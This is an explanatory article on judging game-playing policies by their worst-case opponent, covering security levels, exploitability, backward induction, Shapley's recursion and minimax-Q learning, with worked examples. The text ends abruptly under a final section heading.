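# Game security: judging learned policies by their worst-case opponent

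## What does it mean to judge a policy by its worst opponent?

Game security concerns how badly a way of playing a game can turn out when the other players do as much harm as the rules allow. The phrase is not standard. Game theorists and computer scientists use the terms security level, safety value, ε-safety and exploitability. Most of these terms share one idea, which is to score a player by its result against the opponent that hurts it most, then look for the way of playing with the best such score. The idea dates from the start of game theory in the 1920s. It matters for programs that learn to play by trial and error, because such a program can beat every opponent it trained with and still lose badly to a new one. Game security is distinct from computer security and from the "security games" that planners use to schedule patrols, a branch of applied game theory that Conitzer reviews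 in *Computing Game-Theoretic Solutions and Applications to Security*.

### Players, policies and returns

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation a player can be in. It may put all the probability on one action, or spread it over several so that nobody can predict the move.

These games usually last many moves and are commonly modeled as Markov games, also known as stochastic games. In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Littman proposed this model as a setting for learning programs. Play moves between states. In each state, the players choose actions at the same time, and their joint choice determines each player's reward and the probabilities of the next state. Littman's example is a toy version of soccer on a four-by-five grid. The state consists of the two players' positions and who has the ball, each player can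 step in one of four directions or stand still, and a goal is worth one point. The simplest case is a game with a single state and a single round, such as one throw of rock-paper-scissors.

A player's return is the total reward it collects. In games without a fixed end, authors usually discount the return by multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, for some $\gamma$ below 1. Littman suggests reading $\gamma$ as the chance that the game continues after each move. Kearns, Mansour and Singh (2000), in *Fast Planning in Stochastic Games*, also use the average reward over a fixed number of steps. In either case, $u(\pi,\sigma)$ denotes the expected return of a player who follows policy $\pi$ while the opponent (or the opponents taken together) follows $\sigma$. The expectation averages over chance events and both sides' random choices.

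For a lone decision-maker in a fixed environment, some policy is at least as good as every other from every state. Littman points out that many Markov games have no such policy, because how well a policy $\pi$ does depends on the opponent's policy $\sigma$. He takes a solution from game theory and evaluates each policy against "the opponent that makes it look the worst". He acknowledges that this measure favours cautious policies that can hold any opponent to a draw over daring ones that win a lot from some opponents and lose a lot to others.

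### Worst-case return and security level

The worst-case return of a policy is its lowest expected return over a set $\Sigma$ of policies that the opponent may use:

$$w(\pi)=\min_{\sigma\in\Sigma} u(\pi,\sigma).$$

Take rock-paper-scissors with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, and a player who throws rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2. Against an opponent who always makes the same throw, the player's expected points per round are:

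| Opponent always throws | Player with 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Player with 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| rock | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 | 0 |
| paper | 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 | 0 |
| scissors | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 | 0 |

Against an opponent who mixes throws, the player's expected return is a weighted average of these rows, so it can't be lower than the lowest row. Checking the three constant opponents is therefore enough, and the lopsided player's worst-case return is −0.3. Over a thousand rounds, that player loses an expected 300 points to an opponent who always throws paper. Against a uniformly random opponent, the same player breaks even on average, because 0.1, −0.3 and 0.2 add up to zero.

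The security level is the best worst-case return that any policy of the player can reach:

$$v=\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\sigma\in\Sigma} u(\pi,\sigma).$$

A policy that reaches the security level is a maximin policy. In rock-paper-scissors the security level is 0, and we can show this from the table. For any probabilities $p_R, p_P, p_S$, the three entries $p_P-p_S$, $p_S-p_R$ and $p_R-p_P$ sum to zero, so the lowest can't be above zero. The uniform player reaches this bound because it gets exactly zero in every row.

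The maximin policy in this game has to randomise, since any constant throw loses every round to the throw that beats it. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman recalls that he came to the problem through a video game called sumo, in which a good player also needs some random behaviour to fake out the opponent, and that the learning method he knew would not have produced any.

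### Why authors write both "minimax" and "maximin"

"Maximin" and "minimax" sometimes differ only in sign convention, since maximising the minimum reward is the same problem as minimising the maximum loss. But the two words can also stand for different orders of play. In $\max_\pi\min_\sigma u(\pi,\sigma)$ the player commits to a policy and the opponent replies to it. In $\min_\sigma\max_\pi u(\pi,\sigma)$ the opponent commits and the player replies. Replying is never a disadvantage, so the first value is at most the second. If both sides had to name a single throw in rock-paper-scissors, the player would get −1 by committing first and +1 by replying, which is the largest gap possible in that game.

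Randomising closes the gap. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions, where one side's gain is the other's loss and both may randomise,

$$\max_\pi\min_\sigma u(\pi,\sigma)=\min_\sigma\max_\pi u(\pi,\sigma).$$

This is the minimax theorem, and the common number is the value of the game. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), minimax solutions also exist in two-player zero-sum stochastic games of finite length, such as chess and Go. Because the two orders agree in these games, authors use the two words interchangeably, and the habit has spread to other games. *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (Roman, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the formula for the security level but calls it the "minimax value", in games that are not zero-sum. The lecture slides *Maxmin Strategies* by Jackson, Leyton-Brown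 and Shoham call the same quantity the "maxmin value" or "safety level".

Outside zero-sum games, minmax and maximin strategies can also have different aims. The slides *Minmax and Maxmin* define a player's minmax strategy as one that minimises the *other* player's best possible payoff, and give punishment as the reason for playing it. A maximin policy protects the player who uses it and may not harm the opponent.

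### Shortfall, exploitability and ε-safety

A worst-case return of −0.3 is poor in rock-paper-scissors, but it would be excellent in a game whose rules put the player at a disadvantage. The natural yardstick is the security level, and the shortfall measures the distance to it:

$$\text{shortfall}(\pi)=v-\min_{\sigma\in\Sigma}u(\pi,\sigma).$$

The lopsided player has a shortfall of 0 − (−0.3) = 0.3. In two-player zero-sum games, most authors call this shortfall exploitability. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) and *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) both define it as the value of the game minus the worst-case payoff.

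A policy is ε-safe if its shortfall is at most ε, that is, if $u(\pi,\sigma)\ge v-\varepsilon$ for every $\sigma$ in the set. McCracken and Bowling introduced the notion in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* for programs that build a model of their opponent and play to beat the model. They observed that many such programs could do arbitrarily poorly against an opponent they cannot model. Capping the shortfall at ε limits how far below $v$ a program can score when its model is wrong.

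Published exploitability figures need some care, because a second convention averages the two players' shortfalls. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, add the shortfalls, call the sum NashConv, and divide it by two. If the lopsided rock-paper-scissors player faces the uniform one, their shortfalls are 0.3 and 0, so the pair's exploitability is 0.15. Computing one player's shortfall requires the security level, which is generally as hard to compute as an optimal policy. Averaging avoids this, because in a zero-sum game the two players' security levels are equal and opposite and cancel in the sum, leaving only the two worst-case returns to compute.

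### Average return and self-play as rival measures

The usual way to grade a learned policy is to average its results against a fixed pool of opponents, but that average depends on who is in the pool. Suppose that six of ten opponents always throw scissors, three always throw rock and one always throws paper. The lopsided player averages (6 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.1 − 0.3)/10 = 0.12 points a round and ranks above the uniform player, who averages zero. If all ten threw paper, the same lopsided player would average −0.3 and rank below the uniform player.

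*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) reports average and worst-case results for 43 programs from tournaments of the early 2000s, playing matches of 1,000 throws. PHASENBOTT averaged 232 points a match against the pool, and BIOPIC averaged 196. But PHASENBOTT's worst opponent beat it by 112 points, while no program beat BIOPIC by more than 37. The paper's combined score subtracts the worst loss from the average, which puts BIOPIC ahead by 160 to 121.

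Littman's soccer experiment shows a much larger reversal. He trained one policy by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action leads to, with a second Q-learner as the opponent. The policy won 99.5% of its completed games against a random mover and 76.3% against a hand-built player. He then froze the policy and trained a challenger to beat it, and the policy won none of its games against that challenger. A policy trained with a minimax rule won only 53.7% against the hand-built player, but it still won 37.5% against a challenger trained to beat it. That 37.5% may overstate its worst-case performance, since a trained challenger need not be the worst opponent that exists. Littman attributes the Q-learned policy's success against the hand-built player to luck, because it had happened to learn a defence that was perfect against that one opponent.

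Win rate in self-play is even less informative. In a symmetric zero-sum game, every policy breaks even on average against an exact copy of itself, including the lopsided player and one that always throws rock. Matches against other programs do separate policies, but Timbers and colleagues note that they give only a relative ranking, which can change with the population of programs and need not be transitive. In Leduc poker, a miniature form of poker, they trained a policy with A2C, a common learning algorithm, and matched it against a policy from CFR+, which computes near-optimal play. The A2C policy lost 0.72 per game. Against its exact worst opponents it would have lost 2.39 per game, averaged over the two seats, slightly more than a player who acts at random would lose to its own worst opponents.

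Worst-case performance is also an incomplete measure of a policy. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, but the first is clearly better. Lanctot and colleagues conclude that neither average return nor exploitability is generally sufficient alone, and the uniform rock-paper-scissors player illustrates why. No opponent can beat it on average, but it only ties on average, even against a program that always throws rock.

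### Two games with something to gain from cooperation

Players in a zero-sum game have no reason to cooperate. In a social dilemma, however, joint cooperation gives the highest total reward, but each player risks a loss by cooperating or stands to gain by defecting. Roman and colleagues use two such games, with payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1. In each cell, the row player's payoff comes first.

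Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3/4, 3/4 | 0, 1 |
| **Defect** | 1, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |

Stag Hunt:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | 0, 3/4 |
| **Defect** | 3/4, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player does better by defecting, whatever the other player does. In the Stag Hunt, a player does best by cooperating if the other cooperates, and the only reason to defect is fear that the other will defect.

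Both games have a security level of 1/4. If the player cooperates with probability $p$ and the other defects, the player expects $p\cdot 0+(1-p)\cdot\tfrac14=(1-p)/4$ in either game. If the other cooperates, the player expects $1-p/4$ in the Prisoner's Dilemma and $3/4+p/4$ in the Stag Hunt, which is at least 3/4 in both games. The worst case is therefore always that the other defects. The player's payoff in that case, $(1-p)/4$, is largest at $p=0$, where it equals 1/4, so the maximin policy is to defect. Cooperating with probability $p$ has a shortfall of $p/4$, so always cooperating is 1/4-safe but not $\epsilon$-safe for any smaller $\epsilon$. Repeating the game does not change the security level, because a player who always defects gets at least 1/4 per round on average, and an opponent who always defects can hold any player to at most that.

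Two players who both secure themselves get 1/4 each, when they could have had 3/4 in one game and 1 in the other. Kearns and colleagues note that outside zero-sum games, a player's security level may be lower than its payoff in a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which nobody gains by changing their own. This is true in the Stag Hunt, where shortfall also differs from some formulas for exploitability. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) averages what each player could gain by switching policy, which equals the average shortfall in two-player zero-sum games. For two cooperators in the Stag Hunt, this average is 0, but each has a shortfall of 1/4.

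### What a worst-case claim must specify

Anyone claiming that a policy never gets less than 1/4 has to specify who the opponents are, what they know about the policy, whether they can adapt during play, and whether they harm the player on purpose or only seek their own reward.

Adding opponents to the set can lower a policy's worst-case score but never raise it. In the pool of 43 programs, the most damaging member took an average of 316 points a match from each program. When Lanctot and colleagues trained new opponents against each program in turn, the average rose to 420, so a guarantee against the pool alone would have missed a quarter of the damage. With three or more players, the worst case also depends on whether the other players can coordinate their random choices against the policy being judged.

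The worst-case opponent is usually assumed to know the policy but not the random choices it makes. In Leyton-Brown and Shoham's *Essentials of Game Theory*, in the extract on Perlego's *maximin strategy* page, the player commits to a policy and the others observe it, but not the action the player then draws from it. An opponent who could see the draw would win every round of rock-paper-scissors, so all policies would be equally bad. This assumption can fail in real software. Lanctot and colleagues measured an exploitability of about 9 points a match for the uniform player, where theory gives zero, and they attribute it partly to noise in the estimates and partly to random number generators being deterministic. In card games, the opponent may similarly know the policy but not the hidden cards. Timbers and colleagues let their trained opponent use the policy it faces but keep it from searching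 with the hidden hand, because a true best response is not allowed to depend on that hand.

Letting opponents adapt makes little difference when they already know the policy and the policy depends only on the current state. Kearns and colleagues cite the result that a player in these games gains nothing by also considering the history of play. Adaptation helps an opponent that doesn't know the policy at the start. For example, FREQBOT2, a simple program in the pool, plays to beat the other side's most frequent throw. Against the lopsided player it would soon settle on paper, the worst opponent in the table above. The danger is greater for a player that itself learns during the match, because the opponent can then choose moves to influence what that player learns.

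An opponent's motive hardly matters in zero-sum games, where hurting the player and helping oneself are the same thing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, too, selfish and spiteful partners both defect. But in the Stag Hunt, if the player is certain to cooperate, a selfish partner cooperates and gets 1, while a spiteful one defects, accepting 3/4 to leave the player with nothing. Some guarantees hold only against selfish partners. *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (2017) describes a policy that cooperates while its average payoff stays above a threshold. In the long run, this policy gets at least the mutual-defection payoff against a partner who learns to respond in its own interest, but it has no general guarantee against one who tries to destroy value.

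*Safe Equilibrium* (2022) takes a middle position, supposing that the opponent minimises the player's payoff with probability ε and otherwise pursues its own. The ε in its "ε-safe equilibrium" is a probability, whereas the ε in McCracken and Bowling's ε-safety is an amount of return. In the Stag Hunt, if the partner defects with probability ε and otherwise cooperates, cooperating yields $1-\varepsilon$ and defecting yields $3/4-\varepsilon/2$, so cooperating pays better when ε is below one half. The security level stays at 1/4 however small ε is.

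## How is the minimax choice worked out in a game played move by move?

For one throw of rock-paper-scissors, a table with three rows is enough to find the maximin policy. Longer games have too many policies to list in a table. A player who might face ten situations, with three actions in each, has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 deterministic policies and infinitely many randomised ones. Game theorists instead use backward induction, which starts at the end of the game and works backwards, comparing the moves available at each point rather than whole policies.

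### A tree with three branches

Stanford CS221's *Games*, a set of lecture slides, introduces the method with a two-move game. The player picks branch A, B or C. The opponent sees the choice and then picks one of the two numbers on that branch, which becomes the player's return.

| Branch | Numbers on it | If the opponent picks the lower | If the opponent picks at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −50 and 50 | −50 | 0 |
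| B | 1 and 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C | −5 and 15 | −5 | 5 |

Backward induction starts with the opponent's move because it is the last. A hostile opponent leaves the player with −50 after A, 1 after B and −5 after C. The largest of these payoffs is 1, so the player picks B, and the security level of the game is 1.

The same rule works for a tree of any depth. Every position $s$ gets a value $V(s)$:

$$V(s)=\begin{cases}\text{the player's return} & \text{if the game is over at } s,\\ \max_a V(\text{position after } a) & \text{if the player moves at } s,\\ \min_a V(\text{position after } a) & \text{if the opponent moves at } s.\end{cases}$$

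The values also give the maximin policy, which is to move to the position with the highest value on each of the player's turns. Reasoning position by position finds the true worst case here because the opponent always knows where it is in the tree. Its choice on branch A doesn't restrict its choice on branch C, so the most damaging opponent is the one that makes the most damaging move at every position where it moves.

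Suppose instead that the opponent picks at random. The player then replaces each minimum with an average, and C becomes the best branch, with an expected return of 5. Pairing each of the two choices with each of the two opponents gives four results:

| | Hostile opponent | Random opponent |
|---|---|---|
| **B, the minimax choice** | 1 | 2 |
| **C, the best choice against a random opponent** | −5 | 5 |

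From lowest to highest they are −5, 1, 2 and 5, and the order is not a coincidence of these numbers. Let $\pi^*$ be the minimax policy and $\sigma^*$ the opponent that minimises at every position. Let $\sigma$ be any other opponent, and let $\beta$ be the player's best response to $\sigma$. Then in every game of this kind

$$u(\beta,\sigma^*)\;\le\; u(\pi^*,\sigma^*)\;\le\; u(\pi^*,\sigma)\;\le\; u(\beta,\sigma).$$

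The inequality on the left holds because no policy can get more than the security level against $\sigma^*$. The minimax policy gets at least the security level against every opponent, so replacing $\sigma^*$ with $\sigma$ cannot make it do worse. Against $\sigma$, $\beta$ does at least as well as $\pi^*$ because it is by definition the best response to $\sigma$.

The order holds in general, but the sizes of the gaps depend on the game. Here, choosing C instead of B gains 3 against the random opponent and loses 6 against the hostile one. A player who believes the opponent is hostile with probability $p$ expects $2-p$ from B and $5-10p$ from C, so C is better when $p$ is below one third.

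### Adding chance

Dice and shuffled cards add positions where neither player chooses. In backward induction, the value of such a position is the average of the values that follow it, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford slides add a coin flip to the three-branch game after the player's choice. On heads, play moves one branch to the left, wrapping from A to C, and on tails it stays in the chosen branch. The opponent then picks a number from the resulting branch.

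- Choosing A leads to A or C, worth (−50 − 5)/2 = −27.5.
- Choosing B leads to B or A, worth (1 − 50)/2 = −24.5.
- Choosing C leads to C or B, worth (−5 + 1)/2 = −2.

The minimax choice changes from B to C because a player who picks B now has an even chance of landing on A. The security level falls from 1 to −2, but this is an expected value, and a player who picks C and flips tails gets −5 against a hostile opponent.

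A more cautious player could treat the coin as a second opponent and take the minimum there too. In this game, that player would still pick C but would value it at −5. Littman mentions that Heger applied this stricter criterion in 1994 to problems with only one decision-maker, where the environment's random transitions take the place of the opponent.

### Searching only part of the tree

A tree with $b$ moves at each position and a depth of $m$ moves has about $b^m$ endings. For chess, the University of Washington's *UW CSEP 573 Notes 3* (2025) put $b$ at about 35 and $m$ at about 100, which makes roughly 10¹⁵⁴ endings, too many for any computer to visit.

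Alpha-beta pruning skips parts of the tree that cannot affect the choice at the top. Suppose a program has already worked out that B secures 1, and then finds the −50 on A. The opponent can hold the player to −50 or less on that branch, so A is worse than B whatever the other number is, and the program skips the 50. On C it finds the −5 and skips the 15. It has found the right answer after reading four of the six numbers. If it had taken the branches in the order A, B, C, it would have read five, because it would have had nothing to compare A with. With a good ordering, pruning can cut the work from about $b^m$ to about $b^{m/2}$, so a program can search twice as deep in the same time.

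Pruning does not change the value at the top of the tree. It works less well with chance moves, because the value of one unexamined outcome can shift an average by any amount. The program can skip that outcome only if it knows upper and lower limits on its value.

Even 35⁵⁰ is far too many endings, so programs usually also stop at a fixed depth. They score the unfinished positions there with an evaluation function, a formula that estimates how good a position is, and treat the scores as final returns. For checkers, the Washington notes suggest adding 2 for each of one's own kings and 1 for each ordinary piece, then subtracting the same for the opponent's pieces. A neural network trained on past games can replace the formula.

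This removes the guarantee. Suppose a program playing the three-branch game stops searching after its own move and uses an evaluation it learned from games against random opponents. The evaluation gives 0 for A, 2 for B and 5 for C. The program picks C and reports a value of 5, but C guarantees only −5. Searching one move deeper would have exposed the mistake, which fits the notes' observation that deeper searches tend to give better results.

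If an evaluation is never wrong by more than δ, the value at the top is also right to within δ, because taking maxima and minima does not enlarge errors. However, a learned evaluation seldom has a known error bound. Its makers can measure its average error on positions from their own games, but a hostile opponent will head for the positions where it is most wrong.

### When both players move at once

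In games with alternating turns, a player can do just as well without randomising their moves. Each available move has a single value, and randomising yields an average of those values, which can't exceed the largest. Littman notes that this also holds in games with chance, such as backgammon.

When players move simultaneously, the minimax choice can be a random one. In Littman's grid soccer, a player who tries to step onto a square where the other player is standing loses the ball. Littman describes a defender blocking an attacker who can usefully either stand still or step south. If the attacker's policy always makes the same choice, a clever defender can block it forever. The attacker has to choose randomly between the two to be sure of eventually getting an opening.

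So a position with simultaneous moves needs its own small calculation. List the player's actions as rows and the opponent's as columns, and write in each cell what the player gets. This is a matrix game. Its maximin policy is the set of row probabilities that makes the lowest column average as high as possible. Martin and Sandholm (2020), in *Efficient exploration of zero-sum stochastic games*, write the calculation as a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly:

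$$\text{maximise } v \quad\text{subject to}\quad v\le \sum_a \pi(a)\,u(a,o)\ \text{ for every opponent action } o,$$

where the probabilities $\pi(a)$ are non-negative and add up to 1. As in rock-paper-scissors, checking the opponent's single actions is enough.

For example, suppose a player and an opponent each choose 1 or 2. The opponent pays the player 3 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 2, and nothing if they differ. A player who chooses 1 with probability $p$ expects $3p$ when the opponent chooses 1 and $1-p$ when the opponent chooses 2. The lower of these is greatest when they are equal, at $p=1/4$, so the value of the game is 3/4.

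### Shapley's recursion

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, combined this matrix calculation with backward induction. The difficulty he had to deal with is that a Markov game can return to the same state again and again, so it may have no last move to start from. His solution was to define the value of each state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. In Littman's notation, with $a$ for the player's action and $o$ for the opponent's,

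$$Q(s,a,o)=r(s,a,o)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,o)\,V(s'),$$

$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\min_{o}\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(s,a,o).$$

$Q(s,a,o)$ is the reward for this round plus the discounted value of the next state. These numbers fill the cells of a matrix game at state $s$, whose value is $V(s)$. Since $V$ and $Q$ depend on each other, one starts with any guess for $V$, solves the matrix game at every state, uses the resulting values as the new guess, and repeats.

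Raghavan, in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Single-Controller and Perfect Information Stochastic Games*, works through an example that extends the game above. If the two players' choices match, the opponent pays 3 or 1 as before and they play the same game again. If the choices differ, the player gets nothing and all payments stop for ever. The discount factor is 0.5. Writing $V$ for the value of the state in which payments are still possible, the matrix at that state is

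| | Opponent chooses 1 | Opponent chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses 1** | 3 + 0.5 V | 0 |
| **Player chooses 2** | 0 | 1 + 0.5 V |

A matrix with positive numbers $x$ and $y$ on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has the value $xy/(x+y)$. Starting from $V=0$, the first sweep gives $(3 \times 1)/(3+1) = 0.75$. The diagonal entries then become 3.375 and 1.375, and the second sweep gives 297/304, or about 0.977. The third gives about 1.043, and the sequence converges to $(2\sqrt{13}-4)/3$, about 1.070. At that value, the maximin policy chooses 1 with a probability of about 0.30, compared with 0.25 in a single round. The probabilities are closer together because possible further rounds add the same amount to both diagonal entries, which brings their ratio closer to 1.

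When the starting guess is zero, the result after $t$ sweeps is the exact security level of a game that stops after $t$ rounds. Shapley's recursion is therefore backward induction on a game that ends one round later with each sweep. Farina (2024) notes in *Markov (aka stochastic) games* that good play in a game with a fixed end usually depends on how many rounds remain. Without a fixed end, the player can use the same probabilities on every visit to a state. Shapley proved that such a policy secures the value against all opponents, including those that remember the whole history of play.

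The process converges because the value of a matrix game never changes by more than the largest change in its entries. Any error in the guess for $V$ is multiplied by γ when it enters the matrices, so each sweep shrinks the largest error by at least that factor. *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) derives a bound on the error that amounts to $\gamma^t M/(1-\gamma)$ after $t$ sweeps, where $M$ is the largest reward in a round. With $M=3$, bringing the bound below 0.01 takes ten sweeps if γ = 0.5 and just over a thousand if γ = 0.99.

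Exact answers are harder to get. Raghavan's example has whole-number payoffs and a discount factor of one half, yet its value contains the square root of 13, so it can't be computed exactly with a finite number of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions. According to Farina, finding an approximate solution is tractable when the discount factor γ is bounded away from 1, but it is still unknown whether the general problem has an efficient algorithm, even for two-player zero-sum games. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2018), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, credit Mertens and Neyman with proving in 1982 that these games also have a value when players care about the distant future as much as the present, and that this value equals the limit of the discounted values.

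The recursion uses only the player's own rewards, so it also gives a player's security level in a two-player game that is not zero-sum, such as a repeated Stag Hunt. In that case, the calculation assumes that the opponent's only aim is to lower those rewards.

### Why hidden cards break the method

The Stanford slides restrict backward induction to games where players take turns and see the whole position, which excludes poker. A miniature poker game shows what goes wrong. Both sides put in one chip. The player draws a high or a low card with equal probability and keeps it hidden. With the high card, the player bets one more chip. With the low card, the player can give up and lose 1, or bluff by making the same bet. If the player bets, the opponent can fold, which gives the player 1, or call, in which case the player wins 2 with the high card and loses 2 with the low one.

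We can try to solve this game position by position. After a bet with the high card, the opponent's more damaging reply is to fold, so the position is worth 1. After a bluff, the more damaging reply is to call, so bluffing is worth −2 and giving up, at −1, looks better. By this method, the player should never bluff, and the game is worth (1 − 1)/2 = 0.

But this opponent folds against high cards and calls against low ones, which a real opponent can't do because the two bets look the same. If the player bluffs with probability $q$, the player averages $q$ against an opponent who always folds and $(1-q)/2$ against one who always calls.

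| How often the player bluffs with the low card | Opponent always folds | Opponent always calls | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| one time in three | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| always | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The maximin policy bluffs one time in three and secures 1/3. The player could not have found this policy by analysing the low-card position alone, because the value of a bluff there depends on how often the opponent calls, which depends on how often the player bluffs compared with how often the player holds the high card. The player has to choose how to play both cards together, by maximising $v$ subject to $v\le q$ and $v\le(1-q)/2$. This is again a linear program, but it has a constraint for each of the opponent's complete plans, and its unknowns describe the player's whole policy, so it becomes enormous for a full-sized card game.

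Martin and Sandholm observe that simultaneous moves are a form of hidden information, since neither player sees what the other is choosing. Shapley's recursion can handle them because the choices stay hidden for only one round. Both players then see the new state, so a matrix game at each state captures everything that was hidden. A poker hand stays hidden from one bet to the next, so the game can't be split in the same way into a separate matrix game for each bet.

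### Learning the values from play

Shapley's recursion requires the rewards and the transition probabilities. A learning program often has neither and can only play the game and see what happens. Littman's minimax-Q estimates the numbers $Q(s,a,o)$ from such play. When the player has taken action $a$ in state $s$, the opponent has taken $o$, and the game has paid a reward $r$ and moved to $s'$, the program updates one entry of its table:

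$$Q(s,a,o)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a,o)+\alpha\,\bigl(r+\gamma V(s')\bigr).$$

The learning rate α sets how far the new experience shifts the old estimate, and it shrinks as training goes on. The algorithm then solves the linear program at $s$ to get a new policy and a new $V(s)$.

Ordinary Q-learning doesn't record the opponent's action and takes a plain maximum over the agent's own actions. Its estimates therefore average over the training partner's replies, and a damaging reply that the partner seldom makes barely affects them. Minimax-Q has a separate entry for each reply, and $V(s)$ depends on the worst of them, however rare it was in training. But Littman started every entry at 1, the reward for a goal, so a reply that the partner has never made counts as harmless.

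Littman trained two soccer policies with minimax-Q for a million steps each, one against a random mover and one against a second minimax-Q learner. With unlimited training, the choice of training opponent should make no difference. In practice, the policy trained against the random mover won 48.1% of its games against the hand-built player and 35.0% against a challenger trained to beat it, both a few points below the results for the policy trained against another learner. Neither policy was maximin, since the game is fair and a maximin policy would break even with any challenger. Littman attributes the gap between the two policies to the stronger training opponent, which directs training towards the important parts of the game before learning is complete.

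The Q-learning policy trained against the random mover did far worse. It beat that opponent in 99.4% of games, but it won 26.1% against the hand-built player and none against its own challenger. Littman attributes such failures largely to Q-learning producing deterministic policies, because every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence.

### What happens when learning stops early

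Solving a linear program at every learning step is slow, and games in which one player moves at a time don't need it. Anderson, Darken and Hespanha (2025), in *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning*, study a general form of these games in which the same player may make several moves in a row. Keeping those moves separate leaves far fewer options to consider at once than treating them as a single combined move. Five units with seven options each have seven options at a time if they move one after another, but 16,807 joint moves if they move together.

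In their version, $V(s)$ is the value of a state to whichever player moves there:

$$V(s)=\max_a \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,r\pm V(s')\,\bigr],$$

with a plus sign if the same player also moves at $s'$ and a minus sign if the other player does. There is only one chooser at each state, so the calculation is a plain maximum and some single action attains it. Anderson and colleagues prove that if both players follow these maximising actions, each has a deterministic policy that secures the value of the game. Raghavan lists this class, under the name of perfect information games, among those whose solutions need no irrational numbers unless the rewards, probabilities or discount already contain them.

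Q-learning with the same sign rule finds the values. For games without chance moves that end in finite time, Anderson and colleagues prove that it reaches the exact answer after finitely many updates if the entries start at zero, each new estimate fully replaces the old one, and the program keeps trying every action in every state. The proof works by backward induction. States one move from the end of the game get their correct values the first time the program tries their actions. States one move earlier get theirs at the next update after that, and so on back to the start.

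Large games never meet the condition that everything be tried. Programs usually explore widely at first and then increasingly follow the moves that look best, until the numbers in the table stop changing. The table is then consistent over the states that the two final policies visit. With only one player, the final policy may not be the best one, but the table still gives its return correctly, because no opponent can take the game into unexplored states.

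Suppose that at some state the opponent has found a reply that gains it 5, while another reply, never tried, still has its starting value of zero. A program that always picks the move with the highest estimated value will keep choosing the reply worth 5. If the untried reply is worth 50 to the opponent, the table lists the player's position as −5 when its worst case is −50. The final policies can play each other forever without revealing the error, because the untried reply is never played.

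Anderson and colleagues propose a partial remedy called opponent-informed exploration. The designer lists opponents to protect against, such as ones that follow rules of thumb written by expert players. Training then alternates between games in which one side's current policy plays a listed opponent and games in which the two current policies play each other. Training may stop only when these games no longer reach new states or change any entry in the table.

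If training ends in this way, no listed opponent can hold the player below the value in the table. At every state where a listed opponent moves, the table uses the value of the best reply found so far for that side. The listed opponent's own reply is one of those found, so it can't be worth more to the opponent than the reply the table uses. The argument doesn't cover an opponent whose moves lead to states outside the explored set. As noted in the paper, it also doesn't rule out some other policy that would protect the player better.

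The test game was Atlatl, a war game that Darken wrote at the Naval Postgraduate School in California. Red and blue units move and shoot on a hexagonal grid, combat involves no chance, and holding urban areas earns reward. The scenario had about a billion states. For each side, the team listed 16 existing rule-based policies to protect against.

Without the protective exploration, red's learned policy earned less than its table value against some of the 16 listed opponents, so the table overstated the policy's security level. Blue's policy earned at least its table value against all of them, although nothing in its training had guaranteed that. With opponent-informed exploration, training met the stopping rule after about 500,000 episodes, or about twenty minutes on a laptop-class processor at the reported 2.5 milliseconds per episode. Neither side then earned less than its table value against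 any listed opponent.

The test used the same 16 opponents that the training had covered, so this result was guaranteed if the theorem holds and the code is correct. It is more informative that the stopping rule could be met after exploring a very small fraction of a billion states. The team did not report training a new opponent to attack the protected policies, so the experiment does not measure their full worst case.

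Protection also made the learned values more conservative. Anderson and colleagues attribute this at least partly to training on the listed opponents, which left less time for general exploration. Adding more random exploration, in runs of two and four million episodes, brought the rewards closer to the values from unprotected training and kept the guarantee against the 16 opponents. They leave replacing the table with a neural network to future work. A network also assigns values to states that training never reached, and their theorem does not cover those values.

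## Does playing an equilibrium make a policy secure?

Many programs that learn to play games aim for a Nash equilibrium instead of computing a maximin policy directly. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. With two players, whose expected returns are $u_1$ and $u_2$, the pair $(\pi,\sigma)$ is an equilibrium if

$$u_1(\pi,\sigma)\ge u_1(\pi',\sigma)\quad\text{and}\quad u_2(\pi,\sigma)\ge u_2(\pi,\sigma')\quad\text{for all }\pi',\sigma'.$$

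These conditions do not limit how little $\pi$ earns when the opponent plays something other than $\sigma$, which is what the worst-case return measures. Whether an equilibrium policy is secure therefore depends on the game.

### Two-player zero-sum games

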